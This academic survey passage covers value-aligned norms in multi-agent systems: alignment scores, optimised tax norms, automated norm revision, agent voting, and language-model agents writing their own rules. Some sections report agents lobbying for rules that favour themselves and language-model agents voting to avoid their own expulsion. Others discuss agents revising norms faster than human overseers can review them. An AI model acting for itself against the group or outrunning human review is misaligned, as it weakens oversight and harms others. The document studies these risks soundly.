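A justified violation deals with one case and leaves the norm in force for the next. Judging the norm itself requires knowing its effects over many cases. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure these effects. It describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm can change where an action leads. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has only 80 per cent of it.

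For each value v, a function Prf(s, s′) specifies how much better or worse state s′ is than state s, on a scale from −1 to 1. The alignment of a norm n with the value is the average of this function over every step of every path that is possible under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf(s, s′) / total number of steps

A positive result means that the norm tends to promote the value, and a negative one that it tends to undermine it.

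Suppose each day at the vaccination centre has two steps. Staff first vaccinate the patients on the list and then deal with the last dose. There are two paths: either a listed patient comes for the last dose, or only a staff member's relative is available. With invented figures, the changes in health might be:

| Norm | A patient comes | Only a relative is available | Alignment with health |
|---|---|---|---|
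| Ban on relatives | +0.4, +0.2 | +0.4, −0.6 | 0.4/4 = 0.1 |
| Ban with an exception for expiring doses | +0.4, +0.2 | +0.4, +0.2 | 1.2/4 = 0.3 |

The exception raises the alignment by 0.2, but this calculation gives both paths the same weight. Sierra and colleagues do this for simplicity and suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths when their probabilities are known. If a patient comes on nine days out of ten, the ban alone scores 0.26, and the exception adds only 0.04.

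Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use a related definition. They simulate the system many times under a set of norms N, score the final state of each run from −1 to 1, and take the average:

Algn(N, v) = E[f(final state)]

Here f is the scoring function for value v, and E is the expected value. Likely paths occur more often in the simulations, so they count for more. If Prf(s, s′) is the difference between the scores of the two states, the changes along a path add up to the final score minus the initial one. Both definitions then rank norms in the same order for runs of equal length from the same starting point and with the same probabilities.

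Sierra and colleagues tested their measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. The researchers compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The players chose at random, though in some versions one player always cooperated or always defected.

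When equality meant a small gap between the players' total gains, relative to the larger total, the incremental tax was best in every version with a restricted player. The flat tax was no better than having no tax, because it reduces both totals by the same proportion. When the preference depended only on the agent's own gain, and so barely reflected equality, having no tax was best or tied for best.

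The incremental tax has a drawback that the simulation doesn't show, because its players act at random. After tax, the players receive 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so they no longer gain anything by cooperating. People might respond by cooperating less.

### Searching for the best taxes

Montes and Sierra go further and search for the norms with the highest alignment. Their simulated society has 200 agents with initial wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the system divides them by wealth into five groups of 40, collects taxes into a fund, adds 5 per cent and pays it out. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax.

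Four norms govern the process, with 12 adjustable numbers in total. The first sets a tax rate for each group, and the second sets each group's share of the fund. The third sets the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50 per cent. The fourth sets the fine as a fraction of the evader's wealth.

The model has two values. Equality depends on the Gini index, and fairness means that evaders should end up in the poorest group:

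equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

To measure both at once, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, and make the result negative if both are negative. A genetic algorithm then searches for good norms. It starts with 100 random sets of norms, combines the better ones to produce new sets, and repeats the process. It estimates each set's alignment from 500 runs of ten steps. They also searched for the norms with the highest minimum score, so that neither value does badly. The results, with the untaxed society for comparison, were:

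| Norms optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

In this model, pursuing fairness alone helps equality much more than pursuing equality alone helps fairness. The norms for equality reduce the Gini index from 0.33 to about 0.03 with fairly similar tax rates, between 20 and 35 per cent. But only 36 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest group, and in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of them become the richest members of society. Under the norms for fairness, about 96 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest group, and wealth is also more equal than it was without taxes.

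Under the norms for fairness, the poorest group pays almost no tax but receives only 2 per cent of the fund, so its members have little chance of leaving it. At least 30 of its 40 members are honest taxpayers, because there are only ten evaders. The formula leaves them out because it only counts where the evaders are. Montes and Sierra acknowledge the harm to law-abiding agents. Few people would call this outcome fair, so the high score mainly shows that the search satisfied the formula.

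They also measured how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average improvement from adding a norm across all possible orders of adding the four norms. For equality, the tax rates contribute 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61, and the payout rule only 0.03. The payout rule's figure understates the importance of redistribution because the model still divides the fund equally among the five groups when the rule is "absent". The benefit of an equal payout therefore counts towards the tax rates, and the 0.03 is only the benefit of adjusting the shares further.

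For fairness, the payout rule contributes 0.45, about as much as either the detection rate (0.46) or the fine (0.42). A designer who assumed that only detection and fines affect tax evaders would have missed the payout rule's effect.

The search is not guaranteed to find the best norms. It was also set to stop once a score passed 0.9, so better norms for equality or fairness may exist.

### Choosing norms from a ranking of values

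Designers do not need simulation if they already know which values each norm supports. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses this information to choose from a list of candidate norms. According to Montes and Sierra, an algorithm looks for the set of norms that best matches society's values without including norms that are inconsistent with each other. The 2018 version uses numbers, while *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) does not.

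An invented example for the vaccination centre has three candidates:

- Norm A bans giving doses to relatives in all circumstances and supports fairness.
- Norm B allows anyone present to receive an expiring dose and supports health.
- Norm C obliges staff to phone listed patients before a dose expires and supports both values.

A and B contradict each other, so the centre can adopt either A and C or B and C. C is in both sets, so the choice depends on whether the centre ranks fairness or health higher. With weights of 2 for health and 1 for fairness, B and C score 2 + 3 = 5, while A and C score 1 + 3 = 4.

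A ranking of values is easier to obtain than weights, but it doesn't specify whether one norm that supports health is worth more than three that support fairness. A rule that the highest-ranked value always takes priority would settle the question, but many people would reject the result.

This approach does not require predicting how agents will behave, but its results are only as reliable as the links between norms and values. Montes and Sierra object that the method assumes these links without justifying them. The tax model supports their objection, because the effect of the payout rule on fairness was hard to foresee. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* likewise observes that researchers often use functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value without defining those functions mathematically.

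### What the scores assume

An alignment score based on simulation requires a model of how agents will respond to the norms. In the tax model, the agents do not respond. The evaders try to evade however large the fine is, and everyone else pays in full, even when the norms for the product take 79 per cent of the second-poorest group's wealth at every step. Real taxpayers might hide their money or join the evaders. The score for the vaccination centre's exception would also be misleading if the model left out staff who thaw extra doses on purpose.

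In later work, Montes and colleagues address this problem with game theory. A program turns a description of the rules into a game and predicts how likely each outcome is. The outcomes are then scored by the values. This improves on fixed behaviour, but people do not always play as the theory predicts. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite reviews of well over a hundred experiments with simple money-sharing games, and none of the experiments' results matched the standard model of self-interested players.

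The calculation also needs a measure for each value, and a flawed measure can favour harmful norms, such as the taxes that trapped honest taxpayers in the poorest group. Montes and colleagues want agents to evaluate norms themselves, by formal analysis or simulation, but leave people in control of what each value means. An agent that used the fairness formula above would recommend those taxes however well it reasoned. People would have to examine the outcomes as well as the scores, and correct the formula if necessary.

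Finally, the method of combining the scores for different values can change which norms rank highest. Among the four sets of optimised taxes, the set optimised for the product of the equality and fairness scores has the highest average of the two, at about 0.80. The set that maximises the lower of the two scores averages only 0.74, but it is the best choice for anyone who cares most about whichever value scores lower.

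When several people judge a norm, the result can depend on whether their scores are combined across values or across people first. Suppose Ana gives a norm 1 for health and 0 for fairness, and Ben does the reverse. If each person's overall score is the lower of the two, both give the norm 0, and the group's average is 0. If the group first averages its scores for each value, it gets 0.5 for both, and the lower of these is 0.5. Sierra and colleagues note that simple averages give the same result in either order. But averages also allow a large gain in one value to hide a serious loss in another.

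## Proposing, agreeing and revising norms

An alignment score can show that a different norm would serve a value better, but someone still has to propose the change and get others to accept it. Agents can contribute to a change unintentionally, by behaving in ways that others copy. They can also ask for a change, draft the new norm, or vote on it.

### Norms that emerge without a decision

In simulations of norm emergence, agents meet repeatedly, try out actions and repeat the ones that work well. Suppose the drivers on a new road each pick a side at random. If slightly more of them keep left, keeping left avoids slightly more collisions, so more drivers switch to it and the advantage grows, without anyone having proposed a rule.

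Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged when at least 90 per cent of agents follow it. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that full agreement is hard to reach because small groups with little outside contact can keep their own conventions. But if the threshold is so low that a norm only needs more followers than any rival, a few agents can replace it by changing their behaviour, and the norm may flip back and forth. Researchers also rarely specify how long agents have to keep up the behaviour, so a norm that soon disappears may still count as having emerged.

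Designers can influence which norm emerges. In one simulation, "norm entrepreneurs" suggested a rule to other agents, who adopted it in place of their worst-performing one. The suggested rule prevailed even over an established norm, as long as the entrepreneurs reached about 30 per cent of the population. Morris-Martin and colleagues warn that someone could also use such agents to undermine a society.

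Norms of this kind usually remain implicit. Agents may interpret them differently, and there is no text to amend.

### Revision by an outside observer

A central program can monitor the agents and write explicit norms for them. Morales and colleagues developed two such programs: IRON, which writes norms while the system runs, and SENSE, which writes them in advance. Both respond to conflicts, which are states the system should avoid, such as collisions. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) describes how the programs examine the step just before a conflict and forbid what one of the agents did in that situation. If two cars collide at a junction, for example, the new norm might forbid a car to drive on when another is approaching from its left.

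The cause of a conflict may lie more than one step before it. For example, if a car was going too fast to stop, a ban on entering the junction comes too late to help.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, use longer records. Their earlier program for the ring road adjusted only the fines, while this one rewrites the norm. It handles prohibitions with three parts: a condition that starts the ban, a forbidden state, and a deadline that ends the ban. One example is:

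⟨a car enters kilometre 2, speed above 70 km/h, kilometre 7⟩

An outside judge labels each recorded journey as good or bad. The program then looks for a version of the norm that forbids the bad journeys and allows the good ones:

accuracy = (bad journeys forbidden + good journeys allowed) / all journeys

The program can weaken the norm, for example by raising the speed limit, or strengthen it, for example by including trucks. It can also alter the norm so that it forbids some new behaviour and allows some that it used to forbid. The program can make these changes without information about why a journey was good or bad. In the test, a journey was good if it covered ten kilometres in less than 450 seconds and kept emissions below a limit, though the norm mentions neither journey time nor emissions.

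Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly generated norm. The norms' average accuracy rose from 54 per cent to 56 per cent after weakening, 75 per cent after strengthening and 78 per cent after alteration. Across a wider set of experiments, accuracy improved by about 30 per cent on the journeys used to revise the norms and by about 13 per cent on new journeys.

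These figures measure how well a revised norm sorts journeys that drivers made under the old one, not whether it would improve traffic. Drivers may respond to the revised norm in unexpected ways, and a quarter of those in the simulation ignored norms altogether.

### Agents that ask for a change

An agent may notice that a norm is not working long before an outside observer does. In their 2020 framework, Morris-Martin and colleagues list four reasons for it to request a change:

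- Complying with the current norms leads to a conflict.
- The agent repeatedly concludes that violating a norm is the rational choice.
- It has thought of a norm that would produce better results.
- A norm forbids an efficient way of reaching its goals.

Some agents can also draft the norm they want, which Kampik and colleagues describe as harder than asking for a change. Drafting requires knowledge of the other norms and of the system's history. Riveret and colleagues nevertheless expect every agent to draft norms. Each agent submits a norm based on what it has learned, the most common submission becomes a motion, and all the agents vote on it. Morris-Martin and colleagues instead give the drafting to specialised "synthesiser" agents, so that simpler agents can take part.

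Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, built a working version. It handles a request as follows:

1. The agent reports the action it attempted, what happened, what it had expected, and why.
2. Its synthesiser rejects complaints that the norms cannot or should not resolve, and otherwise deals with the request or puts it in a queue.
3. The synthesiser collects a record of up to seven states: the one in which the agent acted and up to three on either side. The record covers only the agents that this synthesiser supervises.
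4. A learning program called XHAIL looks for a change in the rules that fits the record.
5. The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could carry out the same action successfully under the new rules, and vote accordingly.
6. If a majority approves, a final authority called the Oracle compares the change with a list of revisions that it will not accept.
7. If the Oracle approves too, the new rules replace the old ones.

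XHAIL uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. It can add or delete a rule, and add or remove a condition within a rule. In *Evolving Normative Systems*, a talk on this work, De Vos (2025) goes through one revision in detail. The agents explore rooms in a building, and a deliberately pointless rule penalises whoever is first into an empty room:

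early-bird violation(person, room) when occupancy(room) = 1 and in(person, room)

When an agent enters an empty room, the occupancy rises from 0 to 1 and the software reports a violation. The agent leaves and complains. Its synthesiser gives XHAIL the example that this violation should not have occurred. XHAIL returns an exception with no conditions. This exception always applies and cancels the rule, so the software deletes the rule. Removing one of the rule's conditions would not have helped, since the rule would then have applied more often.

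The researchers planted different flaws in the rules and ran the system eight times for each experiment:

| Flaw | Correct change | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent into a room gets a penalty | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule records that an agent is in a room | Add the rule | 5 |
| The limit on numbers applies even during meetings | Add an exception | 8 |
| The first flaw, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

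The failures came from the synthesisers' partial view. If a synthesiser does not supervise the agent that acts next, its record lacks the state after the disputed action, and XHAIL may have too few examples to learn from. In three runs of the second experiment, the researchers had to stop the learning task because it did not finish.

The experiments show that a system can go from a complaint to a new rule without human help. But they were small, with eight ordinary agents and two synthesisers, so only one synthesiser could vote. The researchers also marked by hand which rules XHAIL could change, because an unrestricted search would have taken too long.

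Values played no part in this process. The ordinary agents comply with every norm and assume that the rules are to blame for any unwelcome result, which makes complaining a powerful way for an agent to lobby for itself. In the third experiment, some drafts deleted the limit on numbers, which would have satisfied the agent that complained but removed the limit for everyone. The Oracle rejected these drafts only because someone had put such deletions on its list.

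The same could happen in the vaccination centre. Suppose the physician agent complains that the ban on vaccinating relatives made it waste a dose. Deleting the ban fits this example just as well as adding an exception for expiring doses. To rule out deletion, XHAIL needs a second example that should still count as a violation, such as giving a relative a dose that would have kept until the next patient arrived. An agent that wants the ban removed has no reason to supply that example, so someone who understands the ban's purpose has to.

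### Voting and arguing

To vote sensibly on a draft norm, an agent has to predict the norm's effects and decide whose interests count. Kampik and colleagues call a voter selfish if it supports changes that benefit itself, and altruistic if it supports changes that benefit the group. Suppose a change gives three agents one point each and takes five points from each of two others. Selfish agents adopt it by three votes to two, although the group loses seven points. If the change instead takes one point from each of the three and gives the other two five points each, selfish agents reject it, although the group would have gained seven points. Altruistic agents would get both decisions right if they could estimate the effects on everyone else.

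Agents could also argue about whether a change is consistent with the population's values. Kampik and colleagues regard this as more sophisticated than voting. Arguing can improve a proposal as well as settle whether it is adopted. If someone objects that staff could thaw extra doses on purpose, the physician agent could limit its exception to doses left over when a patient misses an appointment. The 2020 framework of Morris-Martin and colleagues includes a discussion board where synthesisers defend and amend their drafts, but the system they built in 2023 has only the vote.

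### Agreeing on values

Arguing from shared values requires some agreement on what those values mean and how much they matter. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) object to earlier methods that merge everyone's values into a single system, because the result may represent nobody well. Their method lets agents form several groups, each with its own agreement.

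Each agent starts with a weight for every value and a rating of how well each option serves each value. If the group proposes a rating x where agent i originally gave xᵢ, the agent's utility is

u = −((x − xᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ))²

Here wᵢ is the weight the agent gives to the value. The more an agent cares about a value, the more it loses when the group's rating moves away from its own.

In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car as 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their weights for safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The average rating is 3.5, but total utility is highest at a rating of about 3.1, because the second friend cares most about safety and therefore has the most influence. If the first friend left the group, the other three would agree on a rating of 2.5.

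The agents calculate this without a central program. Each agent repeatedly moves its ratings towards those of its neighbours in a network, while its own original opinion influences it less and less. Each also has a limit on disagreement, and two agents disconnect when their current views differ by more than either one's limit. The groups that remain connected converge on common ratings and weights.

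The limit is meant to keep each agent close to its original opinion, but the procedure compares only neighbours' current views with each other. So an agent could drift beyond its limit in small steps.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the views of 876 people about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The method produced 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups, depending on how much disagreement the agents accepted. The researchers preferred the version with 8 groups. One of these groups ranked becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first among six policies, while another ranked it last.

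The second test used survey data from 36 European countries on religion, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The countries formed either 11 groups, two groups or one. When there were two, one group contained most of the Eastern European countries along with Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly Western European. The paper describes the first group as more religious but also more favourable to divorce and adoption, so the labels on the two groups' ratings may be swapped.

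In both tests, people were generally closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone. This is partly inevitable, because smaller groups contain less disagreement. People in groups of one would be perfectly satisfied without having agreed on anything. The method is therefore most useful where different groups can have different norms, and the paper suggests that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas. It doesn't resolve cases where one norm has to apply to everyone.

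### Value-norm equilibrium

Norms and values can both change. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose that designers keep the two aligned. A system of people and their agents is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so that members can act on their values without violating norms. A vaccination requirement introduced during a pandemic disturbs the equilibrium if it conflicts with some members' values or remains after the pandemic ends.

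Two processes can restore the equilibrium. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms. In value reflection, members reconsider their priorities or recognise a value for the first time. Ajmeri and colleagues expect each process to have a tipping point. If members lose confidence that the organisation protects something they care about, such as security, they may stop complying until it revises its norms. Conversely, a successful norm may eventually change what people value.

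Norms that lag behind events become irrelevant or lose people's trust, while norms that change too fast make it hard to coordinate. Changes in norms and values can also reinforce each other, as when a new norm changes people's values and the new values then require another norm. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that methods from control theory could help prevent such runaway loops.

They observe that existing methods of norm revision often respond only to effectiveness or compliance. High compliance can reflect either agreement or fear, so they call for separate measures of how well norms fit values. Low-risk violations that members commit deliberately and justify could provide some evidence of this fit. For instance, a physician agent might give a relative a dose that is about to expire and record its reasons.

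The proposal is a research agenda and includes no formula for alignment or working system. It also has a conceptual problem: an organisation could reach equilibrium by pressing its members to accept a bad norm. Ajmeri and colleagues say that value reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism, but measuring alignment alone cannot show whether it has. But they do not aim for perfect alignment, and they accept that some disobedience may be desirable.

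### Language models that write their own rules

Agents based on language models can already draft rules, discuss them and vote. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town, they start with a five-article constitution. Its first article states that the constitution is not final. An amendment passes if at least 70 per cent of all agents vote for it.

A high threshold like this makes agents less likely to adopt and repeal the same rule repeatedly. If 70 per cent of the agents vote to adopt a rule and 70 per cent later vote to repeal it, at least 40 per cent must have changed their minds. Under simple majority rule, one agent changing its mind can be enough to reverse a decision. The drawback of a high threshold is that bad rules also become harder to remove.

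Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents write for themselves with rules from an outside program. Six agents running on the model GPT-OSS-120B played three kinds of game. In one version, they began without rules, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. In another, they received a fixed constitution from the method in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which searches for sets of written rules that produce stable societies in simulation.

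In the most informative game, each player gets ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. When m = 1.5, six players who contribute everything get 15 tokens each. But each token returns only 0.25 to the player who contributed it, so a player who keeps all ten tokens while the others contribute everything ends up with 22.5. When m = 0.75, full contribution leaves everyone with 7.5 tokens, less than they started with.

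The researchers scored each society on productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60:

| Multiplier m | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search evolved its rules for a multiplier of m = 1.5. These rules required agents to contribute everything and to punish those who didn't, which became harmful when contributing destroyed value. The agents' own rules were better than no rules at every multiplier because the agents could see which game they were playing. The evolved rules also did better in a resource-gathering and building game, but neither method beat having no rules in a trading game.

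Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed punishment, and infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their members. That inference goes further than the evidence. Their examples of the agents' rules include a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, so the finding is only that no group proposed that players pay to punish others. Only ten of the 30 groups played the game that allowed this. All the agents ran on the same model, so the reluctance may be specific to that model.

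Agents can also write their rules as programs that take effect automatically. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round. They can propose laws written in Python that limit catches, move money or expel members. The software tries out each law on a copy of the current state and shows voters a summary. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

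A full lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 that the agents need. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 and the lake supplies only 28 units, enough for four agents. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each and counted how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
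| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement when fish were plentiful is suggestive but not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The laws hardly helped when fish were scarce.

Rehm attributes much of this failure to the voting. The agents made 2,171 proposals and adopted 531. In 16.9 per cent of proposals, the summary named an agent that the law would expel, and only 1.6 per cent of these passed. In seven of the eight models, agents were also less willing to vote for such bills of their own if the summary named them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the summary named another agent and 3 per cent when the summary named the proposer.

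This looks like self-interest, but the votes also depended heavily on how the proposal was presented. Rehm replayed votes on a single law that expels an agent. The law received 8 per cent approval when it took effect at once and the summary named the agent, and 55 per cent when the expulsion was set for a later round. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words. In another test, adding one sentence raised approval of the voter's own expulsion from 2.5 to 91 per cent. These votes therefore probably did not express stable values.

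Rejecting expulsion is not necessarily a mistake. Rehm's measure counts a community as successful even if it expels a member to save the rest, which many people would consider worse than sharing the shortage. When the community started with a reserve of 100 units, success under scarcity rose to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the 11 successful communities kept all five members. Extended reasoning gave the same success rate, but all 11 successful communities in that case reduced their membership.

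*AgentCity* (2026) describes plans for a much larger test, in which 50 to 1,000 agents negotiate rules and rank the alternatives. The voting method selects any option that would beat every other option in a two-way vote. Software then enforces the rules, and people decide who is accountable for the consequences. According to Rehm, no evaluation has been completed.

### Human oversight of norm change

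Kampik and colleagues take three forms of human oversight from a European expert group and apply them to changes in norms:

- *On the loop:* a person or program outside the system observes the agents' behaviour and revises the norms.
- *In command:* agents propose revisions, and an outside authority assesses them and puts them into effect.
- *In the loop:* agents propose revisions, and the participants, who may include people, decide among themselves.

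In the first arrangement, Dell'Anna and colleagues' program revises the norms. The rooms experiments resemble the second, with the Oracle as the authority, but they use a list of forbidden revisions instead of human judgement. A town council of people and agents would be an example of the third.

Kampik and colleagues warn that agents might change norms faster than the person in command can evaluate the changes. If agents propose a revision every minute and a person needs 20 minutes to assess one, the backlog grows by 57 revisions an hour. Requiring approval before a revision takes effect keeps the person in control, but limits the system to three changes an hour. If revisions take effect first, the agents may build further norms on a bad revision before the person assesses it.

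In their 2020 framework, Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that people should make the final decision where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also want to prevent repeated revisions from destabilising the system. But a person and the system may interpret the system's goals differently, and then someone has to resolve the disagreement before any norm can change.

Reviewers also need to see what a rule will do later. Rehm's software tested each law only on the current state, so its summary of a law that would expel someone in a future crisis left out the expulsion, the law's most serious effect. To catch this, the software would also have to test the law in a simulated crisis.

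## Whether the three levels form a ladder

By definition, a value-aware agent can do everything a norm-aware agent can, so the three levels look like the rungs of a ladder. But the definition from Kampik and colleagues combines three abilities that can occur separately: deciding whether to comply with a norm, reasoning about values, and helping to make norms. Three abilities allow eight combinations, and only three of these have a name:

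| Decides whether to comply | Reasons about values | Makes norms | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A robot behind a filter | Norm-unaware |
| Yes | No | No | A driver that speeds when the fine is low | Norm-aware |
| No | Yes | No | The care robot that chooses meals | – |
| No | No | Yes | The program that rewrites a speed limit from traffic records | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | A driver that passes an obstacle on the wrong side of the road | – |
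| Yes | No | Yes | An agent that lobbies for rules in its own interest | – |
| No | Yes | Yes | The search for taxes that promote equality | – |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A physician agent that proposes an exception for expiring doses | Value-aware |

Cranefield and colleagues' care robot has values but no norms, so if a hospital banned takeaway food, the robot would comply only when another meal happened to suit its values better. To enforce the ban, the hospital would have to block the robot's orders from outside, as it would for a norm-unaware agent.

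Conversely, an agent that lobbies for itself can take part in making norms without reasoning about values. Suppose a delivery agent proposes that everyone else keep a loading bay free between eight and nine, because that is when it delivers. It can draft the rule, argue for it and vote on it without considering what the bay is for or who else needs it. Criado Pacheco describes a design by Joseph in which agents propose obligations to each other and accept those that cohere with their other beliefs and goals. Nothing in the design requires these agents to reason about values.

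Some of the abilities depend on others. An agent can't judge whether a norm serves its purpose unless it represents the norm in some form. But it doesn't need to be able to choose whether to comply. Montes and Sierra's program, for example, compares tax rules without paying any tax itself. The levels therefore form a ladder only by definition. Designers can build the abilities in a different order or leave some out.

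### Other classifications

Criado Pacheco uses the term "norm-autonomous" for agents whose behaviour is influenced by norms that they represent explicitly. The thesis divides them into norm-oriented agents, which put norms before their own goals, and goal-oriented agents, which pursue their own goals while trying to comply with norms. Agents in NoA, a norm-oriented design, have no goals of their own and are motivated only by obligations. They violate a norm mainly when it conflicts with another. They represent norms but don't decide whether to comply, so they fall between Kampik and colleagues' two lower levels.

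Agents on the same level can also behave in opposite ways. The thesis lists six strategies from earlier work by López y López. A "fearful" agent obeys every norm that carries a sanction, a "greedy" one obeys norms that bring a reward, and a "rebellious" one obeys none. All of them can be norm-aware, so an observer can't tell from an agent's level how often it will comply.

Boella and colleagues rank whole systems in a classification that Criado Pacheco summarises. On level 1, designers build the norms into the agents. On level 2, the system represents norms explicitly and agents can choose whether to follow them. On level 3, agents can add and remove norms. On level 4, norms emerge from interaction, and agents sustain them by blaming or excluding offenders. Level 5 concerns machine ethics. Changing norms is therefore two levels below machine ethics, whereas Kampik and colleagues put changing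 norms and reasoning about values on the same level.

*Modelling Normative Awareness* (Rauwolf, Balke and De Vos, 2013) ranks agents by how well they understand norms, adapting a scheme that originally described people's awareness of a situation. An agent at the first level perceives norms, and one at the second also comprehends them. An agent at the third level can predict what will happen given the norms, which requires some idea of other agents' beliefs and motives. For example, it might foresee that if it jumps a queue without being challenged, others will start doing the same. Most of the designs the paper reviews stop at the second level.

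An agent's place in this ranking doesn't determine its place in the other one. A purely selfish agent could reach the top of this ranking by predicting exactly how others will react to its violations. An agent with admirable values could remain in the middle, and would then be bad at proposing norms because it couldn't foresee how others would respond to them.

Another approach is to list abilities without ranking them. On one such list, a normative agent must be able to represent norms, infer other agents' norms from their behavior, pass norms on, and sanction violations. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, the berry-planting agents of Vinitsky and colleagues punish each other but can't state the rule. Such a list describes an unusual agent more accurately than a level does, but is less convenient as a label.

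### Norms that become automatic

An agent can also stop deliberating about a norm that it once weighed carefully. A person, for example, may come to follow a norm for its own sake, without thinking of sanctions. Someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons may later avoid it because they dislike the taste. A driver brakes at a red light without deciding to.

An agent design called EMIL-I-A models the first of these changes, which researchers call internalisation. The agent starts by comparing what it would gain and lose by complying. It also tracks the norm's salience, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how important the norm seems in the group. Salience rises when the agent sees others comply, sanction offenders or appeal to the norm, and it falls when violations go unpunished. Once salience reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it complies without comparing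 gains and losses.

The change is reversible. The agent keeps tracking the norm's salience, and it drops the automatic response if that salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient. An emergency can also interrupt the response, as when a driver has to make way for an ambulance.

While its response is automatic, EMIL-I-A behaves like an agent that was trained to conform and has no representation of the norm. Unlike that agent, EMIL-I-A still has the norm stored and can reconsider it. Kampik and colleagues' levels therefore describe what an agent can do, and an agent may use less than its full ability in most decisions.

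Salience is a poor signal of when to reconsider a norm's purpose, though, because it measures how strongly the group supports the norm. An agent would keep following a popular norm automatically even if the norm had become pointless. A value-aware agent would need another trigger, such as regularly checking whether the norm still has good results.

### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) tests whether agents that act on values or norms behave like people. It uses the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money, here 1,000 units. The proposer demands a share. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets that share and the responder gets the rest. If the responder rejects the demand, neither gets anything. The human data came from five earlier studies with 5,950 demands and replies.

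The value-based agents care about wealth and fairness. Each agent has a weight for wealth, i_w, and a weight for fairness, i_f, which add up to 2. If an agent receives r units, its utility is

u(r) = −i_w / (s_w + c) − i_f / (s_f + c)

Here s_w is the agent's share of the money, and s_f is 1 for an equal split and falls to 0 when one player gets everything. The constant c is the same in both terms. The proposer makes the demand that maximizes its own utility. The responder treats a rejection as no wealth but perfect fairness.

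Suppose c is 0.5 and a responder is offered 200 units, so that s_w = 0.2 and s_f = 0.4. With equal weights, accepting is worth −2.54 and rejecting −2.67, so the responder accepts. If the weights are 1.5 for fairness and 0.5 for wealth, accepting is worth −2.38 and rejecting −2.00, so the responder rejects the offer.

The norm-based agents do what they think others expect. A responder rejects any demand above the average of those it has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the highest demand that responders have accepted and the lowest they have rejected. If responders accepted 600 and rejected 700, it demands 650.

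A third type of agent cares only about money and learns from experience which choices pay. The first comparison was with people playing their first round. The agents played practice rounds until their behaviour settled, except for the value-based agents, which do not learn:

| Players | Average demand | Spread of demands (standard deviation) | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
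| Value-based agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Money-maximising learners | 551 | 59 | 60% |
| Norm-based agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

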